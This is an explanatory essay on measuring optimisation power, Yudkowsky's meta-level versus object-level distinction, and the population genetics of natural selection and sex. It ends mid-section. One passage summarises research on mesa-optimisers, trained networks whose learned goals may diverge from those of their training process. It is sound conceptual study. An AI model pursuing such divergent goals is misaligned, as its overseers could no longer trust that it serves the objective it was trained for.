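# Meta-level and object-level optimisation: natural selection and the designs it produces

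## What is an optimisation process, and how is its power measured?

An optimisation process searches a large set of possible designs and reliably finds good ones that a random draw would almost never produce. Natural selection and human engineering are both optimisation processes. The things a process improves, such as cats or cars, make up the object level, and the structure of the process makes up the meta level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, drew this distinction in 2008. He claimed that the products of natural selection have hardly ever changed how natural selection works, and he used this claim in an argument about AI systems that could redesign themselves. The economist Robin Hanson immediately disputed that argument. Most of the evidence on Yudkowsky's claim about natural selection comes from evolutionary biology and the history of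 technology.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) explains the basic idea with a Toyota Corolla. The car consists of about 10²⁹ atoms, and nearly every other arrangement of them would not be a vehicle. Even if you rearrange only the parts of the air conditioner, almost all of the thousands of possible arrangements leave it not working. The set of designs that a search could in principle reach is its *design space*. A *preference ordering* ranks these designs from worse to better, here from a driver's point of view. The online notes *Order-theoretic optimization* explain that the ordering has to let you compare any two designs and has to be transitive, meaning that if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C.

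The Corolla ranks very high in the driver's ordering but not at the top, because the space also contains faster, safer and more economical cars. It is therefore optimised but not optimal. An optimisation process reliably finds designs or outcomes this high in some ordering, where a random draw would very rarely land. It must do so reliably because a single lucky draw does not count as a search.

### The measure in bits

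Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a number. Take the design that the process found. Count every design in the space that ranks at least as high, divide by the number of all designs, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (designs at least as good ÷ all designs)

If the process found the second best of eight designs, two of the eight are at least as good. That is a quarter of the space, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million design scores 19.9 bits. Halving the target to one in two million adds one bit. A score of *k* bits is roughly what you would expect from making 2 to the power *k* random draws and keeping the best. Ten bits corresponds to about a thousand draws, and thirty to about a billion.

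Biologists use the same formula to measure what Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, call functional information. Their simplest example is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Of the 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible messages, perhaps a thousand would work, including FIREONMAIN and a number of misspellings. The formula gives about 37 bits (the chapter prints 36). If only one message worked, the score would be 47 bits, the maximum for ten letters.

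Real biological spaces are much bigger. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which life uses twenty standard kinds, so a fairly short chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences and a ceiling of about 432 bits. *CoLiDe*, a paper on a tool for designing protein libraries, estimates that only about 10¹⁵ sequences encode all the proteins on Earth. According to *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins*, one molecule of each possible 100-unit protein would take up more room than the known universe.

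### What the number depends on, and what it leaves out

Plain counting treats all designs as equally likely before the search begins, and usually they aren't. The general version of the measure replaces the count with a default probability, which is the chance of getting a result at least this good if nothing had been optimising. Whoever uses the measure must supply that probability, and in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, one reader objected that finding it "is the entire problem". For example, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one scores differently in each place, but you can't calculate the difference without already knowing how hard tacos are to get in both.

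The same difficulty arises in laboratory experiments. For *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries* (2025), researchers put about 100 million random genes into bacteria and looked for any that protected the cells from a virus. They had two recipes for generating the random sequences, and chose one because it kept the mix of amino acids close to nature's and made premature stop signals rarer. The share of working genes could differ between the two recipes, and the bit score would change with it.

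Sometimes the search space has no natural size limit. One critic in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of compressing the human genome into a short program. The task is much the same whether you search programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But if every program counts equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

The ordering also causes a problem because any outcome can look like a target that was hit if the target is chosen afterwards. After thirty coin flips, for example, you could claim that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Yudkowsky's answer is that stating a process's target and power should shorten your description of what happens next by more than the length of the statement itself. That seems right as a test of when to use the concept, though it doesn't help determine the size of the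 gaps in a ranking.

A ranking records only the order of outcomes, so the second best of three scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

The formula also has no term for time, trials or materials. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries everything, usually scores highest on such a measure. Yudkowsky proposes dividing by the resources spent, and he reserves "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient in this sense. By that measure evolution is stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build.

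The bit score also doesn't measure difficulty. Another reader, Toby, asked for ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code will print one. Ten million digits that play as a pleasant song score lower because many more strings qualify, but the song is plainly harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human sees the short program at once, and that a searcher able only to submit whole strings and be told whether each was right would find it the harder of the two. The reply is fair, but it concedes that difficulty depends on the *search neighbourhood*, the designs a search can reach in one step from its current position. The bit score doesn't account for this neighbourhood.

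No one can calculate the score for most things of interest, either. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and treats the measure as an ideal to approximate. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) extend functional information to stars and minerals, and they also acknowledge that calculating it would require knowing how well every possible configuration works. For a cat, the measure only specifies what kind of quantity we are talking about.

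### Flint's alternative

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone pauses it halfway and changes the current guess to 3, it still reaches 1.414. A building crew also recovers from disturbances, since the workers will put back a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not recover, because if one is nudged, they all come to rest somewhere else.

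Yudkowsky's test is how improbable the result is, and Flint's is whether the system recovers. The two tests give different results for Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water molecules in a small region where they would be unlikely to stay by chance, so it seems to be an optimiser if judged by improbability alone. It is not an optimiser under Flint's definition, because a molecule that gets out does not go back in. A drawback of Flint's definition is that it counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimiser. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with the ball at the weak end.

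Flint also doubts that one can always separate what does the optimising from what is being optimised. The two are separate when a robot moves a vase, but not when a tree grows. Natural selection may explain how trees came to exist, but it does not drive the growth of an individual tree. His doubt also applies to some extent to natural selection itself, because organisms are products of the search and also keep it going by reproducing.

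### Natural selection as an optimiser

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary instructions, and it affects how an organism develops or functions. Through heredity, offspring receive copies of their parents' genes, which is why they resemble their parents. Occasionally the DNA changes, through a copying error for example. Such a change is called a mutation, and it may produce something new and useful or something that works badly. The *fitness* of a genotype, meaning a particular set of genes, is its expected reproductive success relative to others in its population. The definition uses expected success because chance events, such as a lightning strike, can kill even a well-built animal before it reproduces.

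In natural selection, mutation makes individuals differ, and more are born than can survive. Those with inherited traits that help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring, which carry the same traits, and the cycle repeats. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand carries a variant that gives it 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the ordinary type. After about 73 generations the two types are equally common, and after about another 73 only one bacterium in a thousand is the ordinary type.

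This is a search, and a better one than drawing at random, because it keeps its gains. If a design needs twenty features, each with an even chance of appearing in any one try, getting all twenty at once takes about a million tries. A process that keeps each feature once it appears needs about forty. Yudkowsky makes the same point in reply to creationists who say that shaking a box of atoms will never yield a rabbit. It won't, but natural selection differs because it retains chance mutations for reasons that are not chance. The arithmetic assumes that each feature is useful without the others. Where that isn't true, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

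Nothing in the cycle represents a goal. Natural selection optimises only in the sense that biologists can rank genotypes by fitness and populations tend to move up that ranking. It doesn't need a *utility function*, a set of numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another. An agent needs such numbers to choose between gambles. In natural selection, mutations occur and some of their carriers die, but the process never chooses between gambles.

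Sometimes gene variants cannot be ranked by fitness. Variant A may displace B, B displace C, and C displace A again. *Optimization* does not count this cycling as optimisation. A change of climate is a milder problem, because it replaces one ranking with another. Describing natural selection as optimisation is therefore an approximation, and it works best over periods when the environment is stable enough for "fitter" to keep its meaning.

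### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The phrase "how much optimisation" can refer to three different quantities. The first is the improvement stored in a finished design, which its bit score measures. The second is the rate at which that score rises, per year or per generation. The third is the ability of the process, meaning how small a target it can hit on problems of a given kind and with a given budget.

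The total optimisation a process has accumulated can grow without the process getting any better at optimising. If a machine always leaves an eight-state puzzle in its best state, it achieves 3 bits of optimisation. Running it twice and counting both results gives 6 bits, though the machine is no better than before. Similarly, suppose one search finds a 20-bit design on its first day and then makes no further progress, while another gains one bit a day for forty days. On day forty, the second has accumulated twice as much and is still improving, while the first has a rate of zero. To find out which search is more capable, you would have to start both on a fresh problem.

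Circumstances also make optimisation power harder to measure, because the same brain can produce different things with different resources. A reader of *Optimization* remarked that he might put together a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, and that on a desert island he might manage a litter for carrying someone.

A cat's design contains an enormous amount of accumulated improvement, but a weak process could have produced it given enough time. Improvement can also speed up without the process becoming more powerful. Once a lineage has limbs, mutations that flatten or lengthen a limb can lead to a swimmer or a runner, whereas earlier there were no limbs to modify. Useful designs then arrive faster, even though mutation, reproduction and selection work exactly as they did before.

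## What separates the meta level from the object level?

Yudkowsky drew the distinction in a June 2008 essay, "Optimization and the Singularity", which he later retitled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He starts with life on Earth before humans. He puts dinosaurs, butterflies and cats on the object level. The meta level includes the natural selection of asexual populations, and sexual recombination, which shuffles the genes of two parents into new combinations.

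The distinction applies even at the origin of life. The first molecule that happened to copy itself belongs to the object level. Natural selection began when there were many such molecules, copying errors made them differ, and some left more copies than others. Yudkowsky counts that process, rather than the first molecule, as the start of optimisation.

### Why a cat is more complicated than natural selection

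You can state the cycle of natural selection in a few words: mutate, reproduce, select, and in sexual species also recombine. A description of a cat would be far longer, because it would have to cover the skeleton, blood chemistry, immune system and brain, and how a single fertilised egg grows into all of them. Natural selection is a hard subject with a lot of mathematics, but most of it works out the consequences of a short rule, much as long books on chess strategy work out the consequences of the game's short rules.

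Yudkowsky attributes the gap to history. Natural selection began by accident, with no earlier search to design it, whereas a cat carries improvements that selection has retained over billions of years. He names only three cases in which products of the search improved the search. Cells bundled genes together, DNA separated information storage from the working machinery, and sex recombined genes at random. Biologists organise histories of life around these events, yet he thinks a smart programmer would think of all three in the first ten minutes of planning a system. Making them work in chemistry is surely much harder than thinking of them, but even with all three, the process is still far simpler than a cat.

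Yudkowsky calls natural selection a "protected interpreter". In computing, an interpreter is a program that reads another program's text and carries out its instructions. Programmers can rewrite and extend that text for years without changing the interpreter. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the genes are the text. New adaptations such as limbs can speed up later improvement, but they don't change how natural selection itself works.

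Unlike an ordinary interpreter, which exists apart from the programs it runs, natural selection doesn't exist apart from organisms. For example, genes specify the enzymes that copy DNA. So "protected" has to mean that the pattern of mutation, reproduction and selection stays the same when the products change, even though the products help run the process.

Something can stay fixed without being the meta level. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system able to redesign itself completely would still depend on the computer's machine code, and ultimately on the laws of physics. He calls these protected levels only "of a sort", because neither does the optimising.

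### A search in a few lines of code

The essay *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* describes a simulation small enough to list everything on both levels. It is a simple *genetic algorithm*, a program that improves a population of candidate solutions by copying them with errors and keeping the best. The population starts as 100 strings of 200 random digits, each 0 or 1. A string's score is the number of ones in it. In every round, each string produces two children, and each digit in a child has a 0.2 per cent chance of flipping. The program keeps the 100 highest-scoring children for the next round.

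The strings are the object level. The meta level consists of the mutation rate, the number of children, the population size, the scoring rule and the rule that keeps the best half, none of which is contained in any string. The program does the same thing in every round, even after a thousand rounds, when the strings may be almost all ones.

In this case the product is simpler than the process, because the best string is 200 ones, which takes less text to describe than the program does. So cats are complex because they result from a very long search in a very rich space, and you can't identify the object level by its complexity.

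Now suppose a programmer adds ten digits to the end of each string, which the program reads as that string's mutation rate. Children inherit these digits, with occasional errors, but the score still depends only on the original 200. Engineers use the same method in *self-adaptive evolution strategies*, where each candidate solution is a list of numbers plus a *step size* that sets how far a typical mutation moves them. The program first gives a child a slightly altered copy of its parent's step size, then uses that new value to mutate the other numbers.

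Selection can now act on the mutation rate, even though nothing scores it directly. At the start, when about half the digits are ones, roughly 40 per cent of the children of a string with a 2 per cent mutation rate score higher than their parent, against 15 per cent for a string with a 0.2 per cent rate. Once 190 digits are ones, most flips do damage, and the figures fall to about 0.5 per cent for the high rate and 1.4 per cent for the low one. The low rate also leaves two-thirds of the children as exact copies of their parent, against fewer than 2 per cent for the high rate. You would expect high rates to spread early and low rates to replace them later, without the programmer changing anything.

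However, only one part of the meta level, the rate, has moved into the strings. The program still fixes the population size, the number of children, the scoring, the rule for keeping the best half, and the way it turns ten digits into a rate. The programmer could move some of these into the strings too, but some code would have to stay outside to read them. Population size is also awkward to move because it is a property of the whole population, not of any single string.

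Allowing changes at the meta level can also do harm. If the ten digits mutate at the rate they encode, a string whose rate reaches zero will copy itself exactly from then on, ending the search in its line of descent. This is a real danger late in the run, when low rates are an advantage, so a careful programmer would set a minimum rate.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes how the AI company DeepMind trained a population of 30 programs to play capture-the-flag in a version of the video game Quake. Each program learned during matches from its own internal rewards, such as points for taking a flag. After each set of matches, the training system replaced weak players with mutated copies of better ones, and the mutations could change the internal rewards and the settings that controlled learning. The players therefore carried part of their own learning procedure,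 and selection could improve it. They had no influence over the rule that winning decided which players were copied.

### One thing can be on both levels

Something can be on the meta level relative to one thing and on the object level relative to another, just as a person can be both a parent and a child. A human brain is on the object level relative to natural selection, which produced it. The brain is also an optimiser that searches for good designs, such as the Corolla, so it is on the meta level relative to the car.

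Yudkowsky also calls the brain a "protected interpreter". People today have the same main brain regions as the first farmers, and all of science and technology has accumulated without anyone redesigning those regions. Animal brains also search when they learn, but most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies.

In his essay, he says that scientific discoveries lead to more discoveries on the object level, but he also calls science a meta-level invention because it tells people how to think. Both descriptions can be right. A measurement of the speed of light is a product of inquiry, while the rule that you should test ideas by experiment changes how inquiry proceeds. It therefore helps to classify a particular result or rule, relative to a particular search, rather than a whole field like science.

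### Are cells and DNA exceptions?

In June 2008 Yudkowsky listed cells and DNA, along with sex, as exceptions to the rule that genes don't optimise natural selection, but he was less sure by November, in *Life's Story Continues*.

When self-copying molecules float freely in water, a useful chemical made by one of them drifts away and helps its neighbours just as much, including those that contribute nothing. A membrane keeps the chemical in, so the molecules inside share the benefit. They also multiply together when the cell divides and are lost together when it breaks up. A group that works well together therefore leaves more copies than a group that doesn't, and division of labour becomes worthwhile.

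Yudkowsky says it is "a matter of taste" whether cells changed natural selection itself. They don't quite change the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, and he thinks their main effect was to open up a rich new set of designs. But he thinks anyone who counts sex as a change at the meta level should count cells too.

A commenter called Johnicholas doubted that sharing a fate was the point of the cell boundary. Chemical reactions go faster when the ingredients can't drift apart, and if that is why cells evolved, they look like an ordinary object-level improvement. According to the reply he received, the immediate advantage probably was just to stop diffusion, but cells still sped up evolution because they settled the conflict between selfish and cooperating genes. It seems right to separate why cells spread from how they affected evolution. Any change to the search has to spread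 through some immediate advantage, so the reason it spread doesn't show which level it affected.

The genetic algorithm helps explain why cells are hard to assign to either level. If the program were changed to put its strings into groups of ten, score each group by its total and copy whole groups, a programmer would have to rewrite the copying and scoring code, which belongs to the meta level. Yet "mutate, reproduce, select" would still describe the program. Cells likewise changed what selection copies and compares, which that summary doesn't mention.

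DNA complicates the distinction in a different way. Many biologists think that earlier life used RNA, a related molecule, both to store information and to carry out chemical reactions. The same molecule would have needed a shape that could carry out reactions and was also easy to copy. DNA only has to store information, and proteins can take shapes that would be bad for storing it. Yudkowsky suggests that anything that changes the available designs so drastically should perhaps count as meta-level, but jokes that his abstractions are "already breaking down".

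He is more confident about DNA's accuracy. DNA preserves information with fewer errors than what came before it, so a lineage can keep more of it. In the genetic algorithm, with an error rate of 0.2 per cent per digit, two-thirds of the copies of a 200-digit string are perfect, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for a 2,000-digit string. If the error rate falls tenfold, the long string copies as reliably as the short one did.

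### Three possible criteria

Yudkowsky's examples suggest three tests for a meta-level change. It might alter the steps of the cycle, as sex does when "mutate, reproduce, select" becomes "mutate, recombine, mate, reproduce, select". It might alter a parameter of the cycle, such as the mutation rate. Or it might alter the search neighbourhood, the designs within one step of the current one. The tests disagree about most cases:

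| Change | Alters the cycle? | Alters a parameter? | Alters the neighbourhood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Cells | Only if the cycle specifies what gets copied as a unit | Not necessarily | Yes |
| DNA | No | Yes, copying accuracy | Yes |
| Better DNA repair | No | Yes, mutation rate | Barely |
| Multicellular animals | No | Indirectly, through fewer and slower-breeding individuals | Yes |
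| Limbs | No | Barely | Yes |

The cycle test is the strictest and best matches the idea of a protected interpreter. But its results depend on how finely you describe the cycle. If you describe it as "vary, select, inherit", sex is just another way to vary, and nothing has altered the cycle since life began. If you describe it in molecular detail, a new DNA repair enzyme adds a step.

The parameter test is easier to apply because biologists can measure mutation rates and population sizes, but many adaptations pass it. An adaptation that helps a species get more food from the same land can raise its population, and a larger population produces more mutations. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that farming may have "hit back to the meta level" by producing about a hundred times as many people, and so more minds looking for improvements. He also asks *how hard* an innovation hits back, which makes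 the effect on the meta level a matter of degree.

The neighbourhood test would classify almost any change as meta-level, since any new feature changes which designs are close by. Yudkowsky also applies it inconsistently. He considers it for DNA, but says that multicellular animals opened up a huge new region of designs without much changing the nature of evolutionary optimisation.

The test is more useful if you separate the position of a search from the moves it can make. In the genetic algorithm, a string has 200 neighbours that are one flip away. After a flip, its neighbours are mostly different, but flipping a digit is still the only kind of move. If the programmer adds recombination, the search gains a new kind of move. Two parents that differ in 100 digits can then produce any of about 10³⁰ different children in a single step.

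Limbs belong to the object level because they are a design that natural selection produced. Sex belongs to the meta level because it changed how selection could produce new designs from existing ones. DNA does too, if it altered what a single mutation could do to a working molecule. Multicellular animals remain hard to classify because they are also designs, but the way their embryos develop affects which new bodies one mutation can produce.

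So it makes most sense to call a change meta-level to the extent that it alters the steps, settings or moves of a search, rather than the place the search has reached. Changes to the basic steps of natural selection do seem very rare, but changes to its settings can't be rare, because any mutation that damages a DNA repair gene makes one. Whether Yudkowsky is right that organisms "hardly ever" change how natural selection works therefore depends partly on whether small changes count.

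### Similar distinctions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides optimisers into *base optimisers* and *mesa-optimisers*. Its main case is the training of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The training procedure, which searches for good values for these numbers, is the base optimiser. If the trained network itself works by searching, for example through possible plans, it is a mesa-optimiser.

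The vocabulary can confuse readers of Yudkowsky's essay. Natural selection is his standard example of the meta level, but Hubinger and colleagues use it as an example of a base optimiser. They reserve "meta-optimiser" for the layer above, which has the task of producing a good base optimiser, and use "mesa" for the layer below the base optimiser.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" adds the questions of whether an optimiser's product has a goal of its own and whether that goal matches the one that shaped it. Most organisms, including plants, follow built-in routines. Humans plan, and their plans can go against the standard that selected them, as when they decide not to have children. The paper offers evolution only as an "evocative analogy", and natural selection fits poorly with its definition of an optimiser, which must contain an explicit representation of its objective.

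The distinction between a base optimiser and a mesa-optimiser does not depend on whether the product changes the process that made it. A mesa-optimiser can be very capable and leave its base optimiser unchanged, while a gene that improves DNA repair alters the process that produced it without searching for anything.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) sorts optimisers by how they work, regardless of what produced them. A *selection* process tries many options, gets feedback on each and can discard the failures. A *control* process gets only one path, as when a heat-seeking missile has a single flight and must correct its course as it goes. Natural selection is a selection process, and a cat chasing a mouse is mostly a controller. Demski notes that search often produces controllers, and that some controllers, such as chess programs, contain a search of their own, so either kind of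 optimiser can be at either level.

He isn't satisfied with his own boundary between selection and control. Evolution doesn't fit one possible rule, that only the final result matters in selection while every step matters in control, because its trials are living organisms and it has no final result. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system rather than two kinds of system.

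Gwern separates an *outer* loop from an *inner* loop by the quality of their feedback. The outer loop is slow but uses the outcomes that matter, such as death or bankruptcy, while the inner loop is fast and uses much more detailed signals, which can be misleading. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get a single yes-or-no answer for millions of decisions. So managers watch quicker measures, such as the number of daily users, and if those measures mislead them, the company eventually fails.

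Nesting an inner loop inside an outer one comes closest to Yudkowsky's distinction, and Gwern even writes of an outer "meta-algorithm" that generates an inner "object-level" one. This arrangement is useful because the inner loop supplies speed and the outer loop limits how long the inner loop's mistakes can last. But the outer loop can do this without changing. In the Quake experiment, 30 players improved their skills and even their learning settings under a replacement rule that none of them could alter.

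## How fast does natural selection work, and what did sex change?

Sex is the clearest example of a change to how natural selection works. How much it helped depends on how fast selection works without it. The simplest case to calculate is a single useful mutation in one individual.

### One good mutation

A species of 10,000 individuals with two copies of every gene has 20,000 copies of each gene. If one copy mutates into a variant that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by 1 per cent, written *s* = 0.01, the variant will most likely soon die out. Its first carrier may leave no offspring or pass on only the other copy of the gene, and a 1 per cent advantage is small compared with the effect of these chance events.

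To calculate the chance that it escapes, suppose each copy of the variant leaves 1 + *s* copies on average, with the number varying at random, and let *P* be the chance that a copy's line of descent survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all the copies it leaves die out too. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard assumption, then 1 − *P* = e^(−(1+*s*)*P*), and *P* is close to 2*s* when *s* is small. The variant therefore has about a 2 per cent chance. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele*, only the variance of offspring numbers matters, not their exact pattern. Where a few individuals leave most of the offspring, the variance is higher and the chance falls below 2*s*.

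A variant reaches *fixation* when every copy of the gene in the population is of that type. The geneticist Motoo Kimura found a more general formula for the chance of this, which *fixation of new alleles* sets out. For one new copy among 2*N*, the chance is (1 − e^(−2*s*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)). In our example, a mutation with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of fixation, so an advantage of 1 per cent multiplies the chance by 400. The formula also corrects the shortcut when the advantage is large. At *s* = 0.6, the shortcut gives an impossible 120 per cent, while the full formula gives 70 per cent.

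Once the variant is unlikely to be lost by chance, its frequency grows by about 1 per cent per generation until it is common, and then more slowly because fewer copies of other variants remain to be replaced. The whole sweep takes about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 200 × 9.9, or roughly 2,000 generations. In a population a thousand times larger, it would take about 3,400.

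The wait for the mutation can be much longer than the sweep. If the mutation has a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time it occurs, it has to occur about 50 times before it succeeds. If copying errors produce it once in every 100 million copies, it occurs in this population once every 5,000 generations, and the successful one arrives after about 250,000 generations. A search that made improvements one at a time would spend nearly all its time waiting for mutations.

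### The cost of replacing a gene

Many genes can improve at the same time. In 1957 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a limit on how many, based on the number of deaths required for a new variant to replace an old one. When selection is stronger, more individuals die per generation for lack of the new variant, but the replacement finishes sooner. These effects cancel, so the total number of deaths, relative to the population, depends only on how rare the variant was at the start. In the simplest case, with one copy of each gene per individual, the total is ln(1/*p*) times the population, where *p* is the variant's starting share. For a variant that starts as one copy in 20,000, this is about ten times the population.

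Haldane took 30 as a typical figure for species with two copies of each gene, where a good copy can mask the effects of an inferior one. If selection can remove a tenth of every generation, one replacement then takes 300 generations, and two species need at least 300,000 generations to come to differ at 1,000 genes.

In 1961, Kimura converted this cost into information. A variant that starts as one copy in 20,000 has a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking over by luck alone, so he counted its success as log₂(20,000), or 14.3 bits. The cost and the information are both proportional to the logarithm of the variant's rarity, so every gene yields about 1.44 bits per unit of Haldane's cost. Kimura estimated the cost at about 0.2 per generation, which gave 0.29 bits per generation. With one generation a year, that comes to around 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian, which he placed 500 million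 years ago.

Both calculations assume that each replacement requires separate deaths. But when an animal dies because it is slow, short-sighted and prone to infection, its death removes copies of three inferior variants at once. If deaths like that are common, selection can replace many genes with far fewer deaths than it would take to replace each one separately.

### How much a genome can keep

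A genome also has to keep its gains despite copying errors. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how this limits a genome's length. Suppose the best sequence leaves twice as many copies as its mutants do. It can hold its place only if at least half of those copies are perfect. With one error per 100 million bases (the letters of DNA), half the copies are perfect at a length of about 69 million bases. In a longer genome, mutants replace the best sequence faster than it can reproduce.

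Yudkowsky made a similar argument about mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which he counted as 3 bits. He estimated that mammals get roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes in the population. He then used the rule "one mutation, one death", which says that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death, because a milder one spreads to more carriers before it kills. Assuming an error rate of one in 100 million per base, he concluded that selection could protect about 100 million bases. At 2 bits per base, everything meaningful in human DNA would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

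In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a genome can have many more working parts than selection chose individually. Yudkowsky agreed about speed. For example, a whole gene can be copied, and a few mutations can then give the copy a different function, which adds a lot of working DNA with little selection. But he replied that copying errors threaten every base that matters, however it arose, so the 25-megabyte limit still held.

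Yudkowsky's own simulation then maintained more information than the argument allowed. In it, couples had four children each, genes recombined at random, and the best half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a commenter, rewrote the program and reported that the sustainable amount of information rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would let all 3 billion bases of the human genome be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation.

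One death can remove many mutations, and the mistake was to assume that it removes only one. Suppose individuals carry *M* harmful mutations on average, and random mating scatters these independently. The number then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about √*M*, and if the worse half dies, the average falls by about 0.8√*M*. At Yudkowsky's error rate, a genome of 3 billion bases gains 30 new mutations per generation. Losses balance gains when 0.8√*M* is 30, so *M* is about 1,400. The individuals that die then carry about 60 more mutations than the survivors.

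This arithmetic is too generous, because it assumes that selection always removes the worse half and that nobody dies by accident. So it refutes the 25-megabyte limit but doesn't establish the real one. Yudkowsky still thought that a gain of around one bit per generation fitted the history of life, and remarked that a dog isn't obviously more complex than a dinosaur. He may be right about how fast species have evolved, but slow evolution in the past is weak evidence that the maximum speed is low.

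### Newer bounds

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) makes these limits more rigorous. It measures information by how far selection shifts the odds of each outcome from what mutation and chance alone would produce. This is the general measure of optimisation relative to a default probability, which here comes from the theory of evolution without selection. Selection stores 200 bits if it fixes 100 bases exactly, but it can also store information by making the better base slightly more likely at many places, each of which adds a small fraction of a bit to the total.

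They prove that the information gained in one generation cannot exceed *kNC*, where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for species in which selection acts on both parents. In a population of 10,000 whose fitness has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, *C* is about 0.0072. The limit is then about 72 bits per generation for an asexual species and 144 for one in which selection acts on both parents, though the actual gain may be far lower.

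This ceiling is much higher than the older ones because of the factor *N*. Kimura, and later writers who reached similar limits, treated evolution as deterministic. Hledík and colleagues show that this resembles the most wasteful kind of selection. In the extreme case, only carriers of a new variant breed, so the variant takes over in a single generation. This gains one bit per unit of cost, because most of the cost goes into making the variant spread quickly, which leaves no trace in the final genome. Very weak selection can gain up to *N* bits for the same cost.

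Weak selection is also the most efficient way to keep information. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes mated freely, and each good variant gave an advantage of only 1 per cent. Selection stored just 0.088 bits at each gene, so no single gene was anywhere near secure, but together the genes held 88 bits. Each bit took about a fiftieth as much selection to keep as it would have if the genes had been under strong selection.

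Harmful mutations still slow adaptation. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated populations of 20,000 with an average of two new harmful mutations per individual, and found that these slowed adaptation "appreciably but modestly". Far fewer beneficial mutations, with larger effects, could make up for the damage.

Hledík and colleagues also ran simulations without recombination, and those populations kept less information for any given amount of selection. When an organism passes on its genome as a single block, selection can't keep the good parts and discard the bad ones.

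### When good mutations compete

The same problem slows adaptation. Suppose two asexual bacteria each acquire a different useful mutation. Neither one's descendants can acquire the other's mutation unless it happens again in their own line. The two lines compete, and one of the useful mutations disappears. Biologists call this *clonal interference*.

Sex hardly matters when useful mutations are rare, because then, as *The effects of linkage on comparative estimators of selection* notes, they mostly take over one after another. For example, suppose one birth in 100,000 in an asexual population of 1,000 brings a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent. A mutation that escapes chance loss while it is still rare arises about every 5,000 generations, and takes about 1,400 generations to spread through the population. Because these spreads seldom overlap, doubling the population doubles the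 rate of progress.

If the population grows to a million, such mutations arrive every five generations, and each would need about 2,800 generations to sweep. Hundreds would have to sweep at once, which they can't do in an asexual population.

Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher worked out in 2007 that, in a large population, a new useful mutation has a real chance of spreading only if it arises in an individual that already carries several more useful mutations than average. If it arises in an ordinary individual, the average soon catches up and its advantage is gone. The speed of adaptation therefore depends on how quickly the group with the most useful mutations grows large enough to produce an individual with one more. That group grows exponentially, so even a thousandfold increase in population extends its lead by only a few mutations.

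With *U* for the rate of useful mutations per birth, their approximate formula for the rise in fitness per generation is

*s*² × (2 ln(*Ns*) − ln(*s*/*U*)) ÷ ln²(*s*/*U*)

The population size appears only inside a logarithm. For a million individuals, the formula gives one improvement of 1 per cent about every 415 generations, though suitable mutations arrive every five generations. For a billion, it gives one about every 190 generations, so a population a thousand times larger adapts little more than twice as fast.

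Improvements to different parts of an organism also interfere with each other. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) applies the Desai and Fisher model to an organism with two separately encoded parts. When mutations in both parts are equally useful, each part's share of the total improvement equals its share of the useful mutations. The total rate of improvement grows so slowly with the supply of these mutations that increasing the supply in one part slows improvement in the other.

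### MacKay's model of sex

Recombination can bring useful mutations from different lines together in one descendant. In a 1999 paper, and again in a 2003 textbook, the British physicist David MacKay estimated how much this helps. As in the earlier genetic algorithm, each genome in his model has *G* binary digits, its fitness is the number of correct digits, and the fitter half of the children survive. He compared children who differ from their parent only by mutation with children who take each digit at random from one of two parents.

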